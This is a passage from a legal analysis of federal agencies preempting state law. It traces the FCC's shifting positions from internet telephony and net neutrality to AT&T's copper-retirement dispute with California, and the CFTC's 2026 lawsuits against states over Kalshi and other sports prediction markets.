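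Whether the FCC considered it impossible to separate interstate from intrastate service seems to have depended on the purpose. In 2006 it wanted internet telephone companies to contribute part of their interstate revenue to the federal fund that subsidises service in expensive areas, so it let them assume that 64.9 per cent of their revenue was interstate. In 2010 it allowed states to collect for their own funds from the intrastate share. The FCC accepted an estimate for dividing revenue, but it had earlier rejected similar shortcuts, such as using a customer's billing address, when Minnesota wanted to regulate the service.

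The FCC did replace one of Minnesota's rules with its own. In 2005 it required internet telephone companies to connect 911 calls to local emergency centres.

### With the cities, then against them

In 2015 the FCC used preemption against the interests of large telephone and cable companies. The city-owned electric utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and the city of Wilson, North Carolina, both ran fast fibre networks that neighbouring communities wanted to join. Tennessee barred the utility from selling internet service outside the area where it sold electricity. North Carolina restricted where city networks could operate and how they set prices. Private providers had supported both laws. The two networks asked the FCC for help, and it preempted the restrictions by three votes to two.

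The FCC relied on section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which directs it to encourage broadband and remove barriers to investment. It argued that once a state had allowed cities to sell broadband, the FCC could override limits designed to protect private competitors, because those limits were communications regulation. It did not claim that it could force a state to let cities sell broadband in the first place. The dissenting commissioners, Ajit Pai and Michael O'Rielly, thought Congress had not given the FCC the power to override the limits.

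The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, struck down the FCC's order in *Tennessee v. FCC* (2016). Because a city gets its powers from its state, the judges held that an agency could free a city from state control only if Congress had very clearly authorized it, and Section 706 did not address the subject. By then Wilson had extended its network to the small town of Pinetops, and it needed a special state law in 2017 to keep serving the town.

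In September 2018, three years after siding with cities, the FCC backed wireless companies against them. The companies were installing small cells, compact antennas attached to streetlights and utility poles, and complained of high fees and slow permits. The FCC limited cities' fees to their reasonable costs and presumed that a fee of $270 a year per antenna was lawful. It gave cities 60 days to decide on an antenna for an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new pole. It also restricted cities' rules about the antennas' appearance.

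The Ninth Circuit upheld most of this in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), but threw out the requirements that appearance rules be "objective" and no stricter than those for other kinds of infrastructure. Judge Bress dissented on the fees because he thought the FCC had not shown that every fee above cost would effectively prohibit service.

The FCC had much stronger statutory authority to preempt rules on small cells than rules on city broadband. Section 253 of the Communications Act bars any "State or local" requirement that prohibits a company from providing telecommunications service, or has that effect, and requires the FCC to preempt violations. The judges still had to decide what "effect of prohibiting" meant, and they deferred to the FCC under *Chevron*, which courts can no longer do.

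### The FCC gives up its power over broadband

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic without blocking it, slowing it down or charging websites for faster delivery. The FCC's power to require this depends on how it classifies broadband. If broadband is a "telecommunications service", it falls under Title II of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC regulate providers much as it regulates telephone companies. If it is an "information service", it falls under Title I, which gives the FCC very little direct power.

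In 2015 the FCC classified broadband under Title II and adopted net neutrality rules. After Trump took office, the FCC, now chaired by Pai, voted three to two to reverse the classification and repeal most of the rules. The order, published in January 2018, also barred states from adopting the rules the FCC had repealed, or stricter ones. The FCC argued that internet traffic constantly crosses state borders, that providers could not run a separate network for each state, and that state rules would defeat its policy of light regulation.

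California passed the strictest state law in response. It banned blocking, slowing and paid priority, as well as some deals that exempted favoured websites from customers' data limits. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 30 September 2018, and the Justice Department sued the state the same day, in *United States v. California*. In 1969 the department had refused even to join a utility's lawsuit against Minnesota. Four industry groups filed their own case against California on 3 October. The state agreed not to enforce its law until the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled on the repeal.

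That court decided *Mozilla v. FCC* in October 2019. It upheld the new classification and nearly all of the repeal, but struck down the ban on state rules by two votes to one. The majority's reasoning ran as follows:

1. The FCC needs authority from Congress to displace a state law, just as it needs authority to regulate a company.
2. Its main authority over communications companies comes from Title II for telephone-type services, Title III for radio and Title VI for cable. Under Title I, it can act only to support a duty that another part of the Act gives it.
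3. By moving broadband to Title I, the FCC had given up its Title II power over broadband, and it could not name another duty that the ban on state rules would support.
4. The impossibility exception did not help. It lets the FCC use a power that it already has over interstate service even when this affects local service, but it does not create the power.
5. A federal policy against regulation could not fill the gap either, because Congress had not given the FCC authority to impose that policy on the states.

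The FCC could instead have kept broadband under Title II and deregulated it through forbearance, which means deciding not to apply particular provisions. The Act forbids states to apply a provision once the FCC has forborne from it, so the FCC would have had a stronger claim to displace at least some state rules. But it would also have kept the powers it wanted to disclaim, and a later FCC could have used them.

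Judge Stephen Williams dissented from the ruling on state law. The Supreme Court had let the FCC choose how to classify broadband, and he thought the choice would mean little if every state could then impose the rules the FCC had rejected. A national provider that couldn't separate its traffic by state would have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. He therefore concluded that the FCC's power to choose light regulation included the power to preempt stricter state rules. Courts had let the FCC do something similar in the early 1980s, when it deregulated telephone equipment and computer services and barred states from regulating them. The majority replied that preemption in those cases had supported the FCC's Title II duties over telephone companies.

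Williams was probably right about the practical effects. In 2021 AT&T ended a programme that let companies pay to exempt their content from customers' data limits. It blamed California's law but ended the programme in other states too. That supports an argument for Congress to set a national rule, but it doesn't show that Congress had already let the FCC's decision not to regulate serve as one.

Other judges disagreed about whether a federal policy against regulation can displace state law. The Eighth Circuit ruled in 2018 that Minnesota could not regulate Charter's internet telephone service because it was an information service. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision three weeks after *Mozilla*, but Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, doubted that a federal policy of not regulating counts as "Law" under the Supremacy Clause.

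### California and New York keep their laws

*Mozilla* struck down the FCC's blanket ban but left open whether a particular state law might conflict with the repeal. The Justice Department therefore continued its case against California until February 2021, when it dropped the suit less than three weeks after Joe Biden became president. The industry groups continued their challenge and lost in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). The Ninth Circuit held that California's law did not conflict with the repeal, because the FCC had given up the authority it would have needed to adopt its own rules. The judges also rejected the argument that Congress had reserved the whole field of interstate communication for the federal government.

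New York then won a case over price regulation, which providers tend to consider the most intrusive kind. A 2021 state law required larger broadband companies to offer low-income households a plan for $15 a month. A trial judge blocked the law, but the Second Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2024, by two votes to one, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case. When the law took effect in January 2025, AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service in New York.

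The FCC had voted to restore net neutrality the day before the Second Circuit ruled. It moved broadband back to Title II, which would have revived its power to preempt state laws, but it chose not to preempt California's. The Sixth Circuit struck down the new rules in January 2025, concluding under *Loper Bright* that broadband is an information service.

The providers had won their long fight against federal regulation, but winning made it harder for the FCC to protect them from state regulation. The FCC could no longer regain its Title II power by reclassifying broadband, and only Congress can clearly protect the providers from the states. The reasoning in *Mozilla* would also be an obstacle to any FCC attempt to override state AI laws.

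### An invitation to request preemption

The FCC has much more power over traditional landlines, which still fall under Title II. Section 214 of the Communications Act bars a telephone company from ending service to a community until the FCC certifies that this will not harm the public. Once it has the certificate, the company can go ahead "without securing approval other than such certificate".

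On 26 March 2026 the FCC made it easier for companies to retire their copper networks. In *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026), its three commissioners agreed that states may not require a company to keep providing an interstate or mixed service after the FCC has let it stop. Most landlines can carry both local and long-distance calls over the same wire, so the FCC reasoned that a state order to keep the local service would, in practice, also keep the interstate service. The FCC relied on the impossibility exception and ordinary conflict preemption.

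The FCC had written in 2016 that its power under section 214 did not reach "wholly intrastate services such as local telephone service". It now explained that it had not then considered how state rules might stop a carrier from ending a mixed service. It also rejected a telephone industry group's request to treat every landline as mixed, and promised to decide case by case. A court that gives the FCC's view only *Skidmore* weight may count the change from its 2016 position against it.

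The FCC also had to address a savings clause, section 253(b), which protects state rules that preserve universal service, the goal of making basic telephone service available to everyone. The clause begins "Nothing in this section", and the FCC concluded that it limits only section 253 and not section 214, which is a natural reading of the words.

In March, the FCC invited companies to ask for a ruling if a state rule stood in their way, even if they had not yet applied to end the service. It did not preempt any particular state law. Commissioner Anna Gomez supported the order but wrote that it did not extend to state consumer protection laws, universal service obligations or authority over 911. But in a footnote to the order, the FCC declined to exempt any category of state law.

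The FCC's main reason was cost. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, cited one provider that was spending about $6 billion a year to maintain copper lines for a shrinking number of customers. Copper theft is also increasing. In 2024, telephone companies filed eleven emergency applications to suspend service because of it, and in 2025 they filed nineteen.

### AT&T takes up the invitation

AT&T has been a carrier of last resort in California since 1996, which means it must offer basic telephone service to anyone in its territory who asks. In 2023, it applied to give up this duty. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's telephone regulator, dismissed the application the next year because no other company had agreed to take over.

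On 20 May 2026, AT&T asked the FCC for permission to end traditional landline service in parts of 360 California wire centers, the buildings where local telephone lines meet. About 184,000 residential and 15,000 business customers would lose the service on or after 1 June 2027, according to the CPUC's *What is happening at the Federal Level?*. AT&T also asked the FCC to preempt any California law that interfered with the plan, and it sued the state in federal court that month. In its complaint, AT&T (2026) called the state's requirements "monopoly-era" rules and promised that the change would "leave no customer behind".

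On 29 June the FCC approved the plan to end the service, as Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Gets FCC Approval for Calif. Copper Retirement* (2026) reported, but it left the preemption request for later. On 20 November it granted part of that request. According to the PCMag report reposted in Slashdot's *FCC Backs AT&T's Plan To Remove Copper Landlines In California* (2026), the FCC preempted requirements that AT&T get various state approvals before ending landline service, but did not preempt California's carrier-of-last-resort rules "more generally".

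This is narrower than what AT&T wanted. Even if AT&T can shut down its copper lines without the state's permission, it may still have to provide Californians with basic service by other means. PCMag noted that AT&T had not clearly committed to going ahead.

### Does California require copper?

The state's main factual argument is that its rules do not require AT&T to keep its copper lines. In the CPUC's *Opening Comments of the People of the State of California* (2026), its lawyers said that a company can provide basic service over copper, fibre, wireless or any other technology that meets the state's standard. Since 2008 California has let companies retire copper without its approval if they offer customers comparable service over fibre. It is hard to argue that AT&T cannot obey both governments if it can do so by replacing the copper.

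AT&T does not plan to run fibre to every home. It wants to serve many customers over its wireless network, but California is less willing to accept wireless as a replacement for copper lines. *AT&T vs California*, from Community Networks, a site that campaigns for local broadband, quoted the state's objections to services that cost much more, have worse indoor coverage, make 911 less reliable or fail in a power cut unless customers supply their own backup. So where AT&T considers fibre too expensive, California's standard could in effect require it to keep the copper.

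These objections matter most in rural areas and places at high risk of wildfire, where people may need to call for help during a power cut. In July, 28 Democratic members of Congress similarly argued that AT&T's mainly wireless replacement was not a full substitute for every household, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Dems Oppose FCC Preempting Calif. Copper Rules* (2026).

However, only about 3 per cent of California households still use the copper network, which AT&T said cost it $1 billion a year. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a research group that generally favours lighter regulation, told the FCC that AT&T divides a limited budget among all its states, so money that California makes it spend on copper can't go to better networks elsewhere. The argument resembles the one about Monticello's shared electricity grid. But AT&T committed $19 billion to high-speed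 internet in California in May 2026, which is some evidence that the state's rules have not stopped it from investing there.

California was also already rewriting the rules. In February AT&T and the state's official consumer advocate had proposed letting a company stop being the carrier of last resort in an area if it promised to bring fibre to a set share of homes there, gave priority to low-income areas and joined the state's discount programme. The CPUC asked the FCC to wait until the rewrite was finished. The FCC's order weakens the state's bargaining position, because AT&T has less reason to promise fibre in exchange for permission it may no longer need.

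### What the words "without securing approval" cover

The legal dispute is largely about the meaning of section 214. California reads "without securing approval other than such certificate" as meaning that a company needs no further federal approval. The phrase appears in a provision about the FCC's own certificates and does not mention state regulation. The CPUC pointed out that when Congress wanted to displace state rules, in section 253, it named state and local requirements and directed the FCC to preempt them. The CPUC also invoked the presumption against preemption.

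The FCC reads the phrase to cover approval from anyone. The ordinary meaning of the words supports this reading, and section 214 also gives states a more limited role. A state can raise objections with the FCC before it grants a certificate, and can sue a company that ends service without one. The FCC argues that Congress would not have given states these rights if they could refuse permission afterwards.

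The FCC's reading still has to fit with section 152(b), which reserves local service to the states. In *Louisiana*, the company could keep separate interstate and state accounts for the same switch. A company cannot remove a copper wire for interstate calls and keep it for local ones, so the FCC has a better case for the impossibility exception here than it had in 1986. But California regulates whether residents can get basic telephone service, and AT&T can provide that without copper if it pays for a good enough replacement. A court might accept the FCC's power to end the old service and still let California set standards for the new one. The FCC's decision not to preempt the carrier-of-last-resort rules as a whole makes that outcome easier to reach.

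California had already sued the FCC in June over the March order, and in the November order the FCC first used the power it had claimed in March (Neenan, 2026, *California Mulling its Options After FCC Partially Blocks State Copper Rules*). On 25 November the CPUC challenged the new order in the Ninth Circuit. An association of rural counties, a consumer group and a communications workers' union have also asked for court review (Rural County Representatives of California, 2026, *RCRC, TURN and CWA Seek Court Review of FCC Decision*). California had asked the judge in September to dismiss AT&T's lawsuit, which was still pending in November.

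The CPUC must file its opening brief in the Ninth Circuit by 16 February 2027, and the FCC must answer by 15 March. AT&T could start disconnecting customers on 1 June, possibly before the judges have ruled.

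## The Commodity Futures Trading Commission: from opposing Kalshi to suing states, 1974 to 2026

In 1974 Congress created the CFTC and gave it "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures, which are agreements to trade something at a set price on a later date. The agency now relies on those words when it sues states that treat contracts on football games as gambling. Congress had done nearly the opposite with telephones when it created the FCC, reserving local service to the states.

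### Why Congress wanted one regulator for futures

A farmer can sell a futures contract in spring to fix the price of wheat she will harvest in autumn. The buyer may be a speculator who has no use for wheat but expects its price to rise. In the nineteenth century, many states regarded such speculators as little different from gamblers. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2026) against Wisconsin cites a New York law against keeping a room for bets on future prices, and an Illinois court that called futures trading "a crime against the state" in 1888. Justice Holmes took a more favorable view in 1905, describing speculation by competent people as "the self-adjustment of society to the probable".

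Congress began regulating grain futures in the 1920s, but traders still risked prosecution under state law. In 1973 the exchanges asked for a single federal policy. The 1974 Act extended federal regulation well beyond farm products and added the exclusive jurisdiction clause. One senator warned that overlapping regulation by the states and other federal agencies could cause "total chaos". Another said the drafters had cut some limiting words "to assure that Federal preemption is complete".

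The same section has a savings clause. Except as already provided, the section does not limit the jurisdiction of other regulators "under the laws of the United States or of any State". State gambling regulators say this protects them. The CFTC can answer that the opening exception puts exchange-traded futures outside their authority. The clause therefore helps a state only if the contract falls outside the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction.

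Later amendments gave both sides more arguments. In 1978 and 1982 Congress let states enforce general fraud laws and apply their own laws to trades made outside registered exchanges. In 1992 it allowed the CFTC to exempt certain private contracts from the requirement to trade on an exchange. For those contracts, Congress expressly overrode state laws on gaming and on bucket shops, which were businesses that took bets on market prices without placing any orders.

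Congress has never explicitly displaced gambling laws for contracts traded on exchanges. States infer that it left those laws in force, because it names them when it wants to displace them. The CFTC infers that Congress had no need to name them, because it had already displaced them in 1974. The CFTC is probably right about wheat or oil futures, given what the senators said, but nobody in 1974 was discussing bets on football.

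### How a football game might become a swap

A swap is usually a private contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. Swaps worsened the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, which also limited the OCC, put them under the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction. Congress defined swaps very broadly, to include contracts whose payment depends on whether an event occurs, if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

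Dodd-Frank also contains a provision known as the special rule. Under it, the CFTC "may" ban an event contract that it finds contrary to the public interest, if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or activity that is illegal under federal or state law. The CFTC can add similar activities by regulation. In 2011 it implemented the special rule with Rule 40.11, which goes further than the statute by forbidding exchanges to list such contracts.

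The CFTC's own Rule 40.11 seems to prohibit the contracts it is defending, because a contract on a football game looks like gaming. In the Wisconsin complaint, the CFTC cited the rule as one of its safeguards without explaining why sports contracts don't count as gaming. It did address the rule's ban on activity that is illegal under state law. It argued that offering event contracts on a registered exchange cannot break state law, because federal law displaces any state law that would forbid it. This argument is circular unless one already accepts that federal law displaces the state's.

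The 2010 Senate debate poses a problem for both sides. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who helped write the law's provisions on swaps, said that contracts on events such as the Super Bowl would be "used solely for gambling", and that the CFTC needed the power to stop them. She plainly didn't want them on exchanges, but she also seems to have assumed that the CFTC, rather than the states, would keep them off.

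An exchange can list a new contract without the CFTC's prior approval if it certifies that the contract complies with the law. By April 2026, at least eight exchanges had certified more than 3,000 event contracts between them.

### A 60-cent contract on a football game

Suppose a contract on a game between Green Bay and Chicago costs 60 cents and pays $1 if Green Bay wins. A fan buys 100 contracts for $60. If Green Bay wins, she receives $100, a profit of $40, and if it loses, she loses her $60. She could make or lose the same amounts by betting $60 at a sportsbook at odds of 2 to 3, which American bookmakers write as -150.

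The two businesses work differently. On the exchange, another trader has paid $40 to take the opposite side, and the exchange earns fees whichever team wins. The fan can also sell early. If Green Bay leads at half-time and the price has risen to 85 cents, she can sell and receive $85.

A sportsbook sets its own prices and normally takes the other side of the bet. It might charge the equivalent of 63 cents for Green Bay and 41 cents for Chicago. Together the two bets cost $1.04, and exactly one will pay a dollar, so the sportsbook's margin is 4 cents. The differences from Kalshi are limited, though, because many sportsbooks will buy back a bet before the game ends, and an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, trades on Kalshi's exchange.

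The CFTC's label fits the contract because a Green Bay win has commercial consequences for bars, hotels and broadcasters, and a bar owner might want to insure against a bad season. Wisconsin's label also fits, because state law defines a bet as a bargain in which someone stands to win or lose something of value "dependent upon chance even though accompanied by some skill".

Both definitions are also too broad. If any game with economic consequences can be the basis for a swap, then a sportsbook's ticket is a swap too. Ordinary customers may trade swaps only on registered exchanges, so every licensed sportsbook in the country would have been breaking federal law since 2010. Wisconsin's definition, read literally, could cover the Chicago grain market, because a wheat future depends partly on the weather and its buyer stands to win or lose money. The definitions alone don't show where Congress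 wanted to draw the line, so a court has to work that out.

### The CFTC changes sides

The CFTC once opposed Kalshi. Kalshi had been a registered exchange since 2020, and in 2023 it tried to list contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC banned them under the special rule. It reasoned that betting on elections was gaming, and that many states made such bets illegal.

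Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal trial court in Washington ruled for the company in *KalshiEX v. CFTC*. She concluded that "gaming" refers to games, and an election is not a game. She also found that the special rule's category of unlawful activity did not apply, because it covers only events that are themselves unlawful, and elections are legal. The appeals court declined to suspend her ruling, so Kalshi could offer contracts on that November's presidential election.

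Kalshi's arguments in that case became a problem for the company after it began listing contracts on games in January 2025. To show that elections were not gaming, it had told Cobb that "gaming" covered contracts on actual games, and that Congress had not wanted sports betting on derivatives exchanges.

In May 2024, the CFTC had voted three to two to propose a rule against contracts on politics and sports. The agency's chairman at the time said he did not want to become an "election cop", according to ThinkAdvisor's *CFTC Sues States Over Prediction Markets in Unprecedented Move* (2026). After President Trump returned to office, the agency dropped its appeal against Cobb's decision in May 2025, and its new chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew the 2024 proposal in early 2026.

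Congress designed the CFTC as a commission of five, with no more than three members from one party. But the previous commissioners left during 2025, and when Selig took office that December he was the only member. While the other four seats stayed empty, he could approve a lawsuit or a proposed rule on his own.

Selig started with the mildest of an agency's legal options. On 17 February 2026 the CFTC filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the Ninth Circuit supporting exclusive federal jurisdiction, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Arizona Files First Criminal Charges Against a Prediction Market* (2026). That month he also warned anyone who challenged the agency's authority that "we will see you in court", as Front Office Sports' *Trump Administration Sues 3 States to Block Prediction-Market Regulations* (2026) reported.

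By then the industry had unusually good connections to the government. Donald Trump Jr. was an adviser to both Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, and the president's media company had announced its own prediction market. Yaakov Roth, who had represented Kalshi against the CFTC, was a senior official in the Justice Department's civil division. *Yaakov M. Roth* (2025), a Department of Justice staff profile, records that he came from the law firm Jones Day. His name appears on the government's complaint against Wisconsin, and by November 2026 he was Kalshi's general counsel. None of this proves that Kalshi or the president's family asked for the lawsuits, since an agency that believes it has exclusive jurisdiction has its own reason to defend it.

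In 2024 the CFTC was telling the public that sports contracts did not belong on exchanges. Its reversal weakens its legal position in one respect, because since *Loper Bright* an agency that has changed its reading of a statute has a harder time persuading judges.

### Eleven states in under eight months

Between 2 April and 13 November 2026, the CFTC sued ten states and intervened on Kalshi's side in the company's case against an eleventh, Rhode Island.

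| Date in 2026 | State | What the state had done |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Arizona | Filed twenty criminal counts against Kalshi |
| 2 April | Connecticut | Sent three cease-and-desist letters to operators |
| 2 April | Illinois | Sent cease-and-desist orders and declared prediction markets illegal gambling |
| 24 April | New York | Sent Kalshi a cease-and-desist letter and sued Coinbase and Gemini |
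| 28 April | Wisconsin | Sued five groups of companies over sports contracts |
| 19 May | Minnesota | Made it a felony to operate a prediction market |
| 28 May | Rhode Island | Sued Kalshi in state court |
| 12 June | New Mexico | Acted against sports contracts |
| By 24 June | Kentucky | Tried to keep registered exchanges out of the state |
| 27 October | Utah | Sued Kalshi |
| 13 November | Arkansas | Brought a consumer protection case against Kalshi |

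Arizona had charged Kalshi with running an unlicensed gambling business and taking bets on state elections, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Charges Kalshi With Illegal Gambling Operation, Election Wagering*. Route Fifty's *Feds sue three states over prediction markets regulations* (2026) described the letters from Connecticut and Illinois, and Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Sues New York to Assert Prediction Market Oversight* (2026) covered New York's actions.

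Companies and states often raced each other to court. Kalshi sued Arizona's gaming department four days before the state charged the company. In Rhode Island, Kalshi and the state sued each other on the same day, Kalshi in federal court and the state in its own courts, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Predicting Litigation Success over Multiple States*. The CFTC joined a week later.

Unlike the other states, Minnesota passed a new law. The ban would have taken effect on 1 August, and the CFTC sued the day after Governor Tim Walz signed it. Selig argued that the ban would make felons of people who sell weather and crop contracts that farmers have used for decades, according to FX News Group's *CFTC takes Minnesota to Court to block state law concerning prediction markets*. A judge blocked the law in late July. The law was probably the easiest state measure to attack, since weather contracts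 resemble ordinary futures far more than football contracts do.

The Block's *Kentucky becomes latest state sued by CFTC over prediction markets* counted Kentucky as the ninth state the CFTC had sued. All nine had Democratic governors, although Republican-led states such as Utah and Ohio were also resisting the exchanges. The CFTC later sued Utah and Arkansas, which both had Republican governors.

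The Arkansas case also tests how far the CFTC's claim reaches. Tupikova (2026) reported in *CFTC Sues Arkansas to Halt Its State Court Case on Kalshi* that the state had sued under consumer protection law. It was seeking civil penalties that could run to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Sues Arkansas to Defend Federal Jurisdiction Over Prediction Markets* (2026). If the CFTC wins there, the exchanges will escape state consumer protection claims like this one as well as gambling codes.

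### What the CFTC asked for in Wisconsin and Utah

On 23 April Wisconsin's attorney general, Joshua Kaul, sued Kalshi, Polymarket, Crypto.com, Coinbase and Robinhood in state court. He accused them of "disguising" sports bets as event contracts and argued that this made them a public nuisance. He asked the court to stop them from offering sports contracts in Wisconsin. He had not filed criminal charges, although the gambling offences he cited are felonies.

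The CFTC and the Justice Department sued the state, Kaul and Governor Tony Evers five days later. They argued that the exclusive jurisdiction clause expressly displaces Wisconsin's gambling law, that federal law occupies the whole field of exchange-traded derivatives, and that the state law conflicts with federal law. They asked for two main orders:

- a declaration that Wisconsin's gambling laws are invalid as applied to contracts on registered exchanges, whether a customer trades directly or through a broker such as Robinhood;
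- a permanent injunction that would stop state officials from enforcing those laws against the contracts, or even investigating.

The CFTC wants to stop both state investigations and state lawsuits, while in *Cuomo* the Comptroller blocked only New York's own subpoenas.

The CFTC's claim that companies cannot obey both federal and state law rests on its regulation requiring exchanges to give traders "impartial access". The CFTC argued that if Wisconsin bans a contract, an exchange cannot offer it impartially nationwide. A state could reply that an exchange is still impartial if it refuses the contract to everyone in a state that bans it.

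Kalshi sued Utah in February 2026 and lost in August, when Judge Robert Shelby entered final judgment for the state. Utah then sued Kalshi on 20 October, calling it "the manager of a back-alley gambling den". A week later the CFTC sued Utah, asking the federal court to stop the state's lawsuit and bar it from investigating "CFTC-regulated entities and their affiliates and partners", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Federal government sues Utah, seeks stop to the state’s lawsuit against Kalshi* (2026).

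A judgment normally binds only the parties to the case. The federal government had not been a party to Kalshi's case, so it could ask for a fresh ruling on the question the company had just lost. Its suit went to the same judge, Shelby, who told the CFTC's lawyers in November that they had a "steep hill to climb".

### Utah charges Kalshi's founders

The day after the CFTC sued, Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown, filed fourteen criminal charges against Kalshi and its co-founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara. Twelve were felony counts of promoting online gambling. The other two were a more serious felony count, for a pattern of unlawful activity, and a misdemeanour. The charges rested on twelve bets, worth $114 in all, that a state agent had placed over two weeks, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah files 14 criminal charges against Kalshi and its founders* (2026). One bet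 was on a hockey game between the Utah Mammoth and the Colorado Avalanche.

Kalshi stopped operating in Utah on 23 November. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *With founders facing criminal charges in Utah, Kalshi decides to ‘pause operations’* (2026), a spokesperson said it did so because of the August judgment and because Shelby had not yet granted the CFTC's emergency request to hold off the state. She said more than 177,000 people in Utah used the site. Brown moved to drop the charges the next day, but in a way that lets him refile them. "Kalshi has pulled out of Utah, and if it returns, so will the charges," he said in The Salt Lake Tribune's *After Kalshi pulls out of Utah, state moves to drop criminal charges* (2026). By his count, seven prediction market companies had agreed to leave the state.

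Roth, speaking for Kalshi, said that "good faith jurisdictional disagreements should never be criminalized". The complaint is reasonable, since appeals courts disagree about the law and two people faced felony charges over it. But Kalshi had kept operating in Utah after losing in federal court there. The charges came before the CFTC could get an order to protect the company, so the agency's lawsuit did not keep Kalshi in the state.

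### How the appeals courts divided

Kalshi won the first appeal. New Jersey had ordered it to stop offering sports contracts, a trial judge had blocked the state in 2025, and on 6 April 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, agreed with the company in *KalshiEX v. Flaherty*. As the CFTC quoted the decision in its Wisconsin complaint, the reasoning has three steps:

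1. Sports contracts are swaps under the 2010 definition.
2. The CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over swaps that trade on exchanges it licenses.
3. Federal law displaces state laws that "directly interfere" with those swaps, and a ban on offering them does so.

The decision came four days after the CFTC's first three lawsuits, and the agency cited it from then on.

Nevada won in the Ninth Circuit in August. The trial judge, Andrew Gordon, had at first protected Kalshi but changed his mind in November 2025. He concluded that a contract on a game's winner is not a swap, rejecting what later became the first step in the Third Circuit's reasoning. In his view, a swap depends on whether an event occurs, while a contract on the winner depends on the event's outcome, since the game occurs whoever wins. That distinction is thin, because "Green Bay wins" also describes an event. His broader reason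 was more persuasive. On Kalshi's reading, nearly all sports betting would have moved from the states and tribes to the CFTC in 2010, and Congress gave no sign that it meant to do that.

The Ninth Circuit also covers Arizona, so its ruling puts pressure on the order that the federal government won there in May.

Judge Shelby reasoned similarly in his August decision in Utah. According to the Utah Attorney General's *Federal judge grants Utah summary judgment*, he explained that states have traditionally regulated gambling and that Congress has supported them since the early 1800s. He found it implausible that Congress had quietly reversed this in a law about the financial crisis. Kalshi appealed to the Tenth Circuit and asked it to block Utah's enforcement during the appeal. Two judges refused on 8 September, according to Law360's *10th Circ. Won't Block Utah Enforcement Amid Kalshi Appeal*,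 but they did not decide the appeal itself.

On 18 November the Fourth Circuit ruled two to one that Maryland could enforce its sports-wagering law against Kalshi. The trial judge, Adam Abelson, had ruled for the state in 2025 even while assuming for the sake of argument that the contracts were swaps. He started from the presumption against preemption, then pointed to the 1992 amendment, in which Congress displaced gaming laws for certain contracts that do not trade on exchanges, and to the special rule, which refers to activity that is unlawful under state law. That reference would have had much less effect if federal law had already preempted state gambling law.

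The states have won two of the three full appeals. Abelson's approach seems stronger than Gordon's because it doesn't require deciding whether a football contract is a swap. Its weak point is the word "exclusive", which must have some effect for the swaps the CFTC does regulate.

### New Jersey asks the Supreme Court to decide

New Jersey petitioned the Supreme Court on 2 September, according to NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). Disagreement between appeals courts is one of the main reasons the justices take a case, and the courts clearly disagree here. Two associations of gaming regulators pointed out that federal law shields a Kalshi contract in New Jersey while state law applies to the same contract elsewhere (Tupikova, 2026, *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi*).

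Ohio then led a brief for 39 states and the District of Columbia, asking the Supreme Court to hear the case. The National Football League and the Cabazon Band, a Californian tribe, also supported the petition, according to *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026). A coalition of 39 states must include many led by Republicans, so it is hard to treat the brief as Democratic resistance to a Republican president.

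The New Jersey case might not settle every argument the CFTC makes. Kalshi argued field and conflict preemption there, and the Third Circuit's test, whether a state law directly interferes with trading, applies to arguments of that kind. In its own lawsuits the CFTC also claims express preemption, arguing that the words "exclusive jurisdiction" displace state law by themselves. The Supreme Court usually reviews only what the lower court decided. If it ruled for New Jersey on field and conflict preemption alone, the CFTC could keep making the express preemption argument in its other cases. A ruling that football contracts are not swaps would leave the CFTC much less room to argue preemption, because all of these arguments depend on the contracts being swaps.

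CDC Gaming's *No prediction market cases on first Supreme Court docket* (2026) reported that the justices' first list of new cases for the term included none on prediction markets. By early December they had not agreed to hear New Jersey's case.

Litigation has continued in the lower courts. Connecticut sent nine more cease-and-desist letters on 10 September, and the CFTC asked for an early injunction against the state the next day, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Asks Court to Block Connecticut a Day After Its Nine Cease-and-Desists*. The CFTC had sued Connecticut more than five months earlier.

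### One national exchange and fifty gambling codes

The CFTC's best argument is that state gambling rules could split an exchange's market. Buyers and sellers need to meet in one place, and the price is useful because it combines what all of them know. State gambling codes often require a local licence, local fees and particular hardware. An exchange that had to satisfy fifty of them might need a separate pool of traders in each state, with fewer people in each and worse prices. Splitting customers by state hurts a sportsbook less, because it sets its own prices and doesn't need to match customers in Ohio with customers in New Jersey.

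The argument has some historical support. States once banned futures that turned out to be valuable, and Minnesota's 2026 law reached well beyond sports. Congress also considered dividing the CFTC's authority by the subject of the contract, but a Senate committee rejected the idea in 1978. The committee added that a market should not fall outside the CFTC's jurisdiction merely because it lacked the traditional functions of hedging and revealing prices. That reasoning comes close to answering the later complaint that nobody needs to hedge a football game.

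The practical side of the case is weaker since the events in Utah, where users now see a message that some markets are unavailable in their state. Kalshi can evidently block markets in one state and keep trading in the others. The CFTC might answer that this breaks its impartial access rule, but it wrote that rule and could amend it, much as the OCC rewrote its fee rule during the Illinois litigation. A state that only wants to keep sports contracts out needs the exchange to stop selling them there, not to follow a complicated local code.

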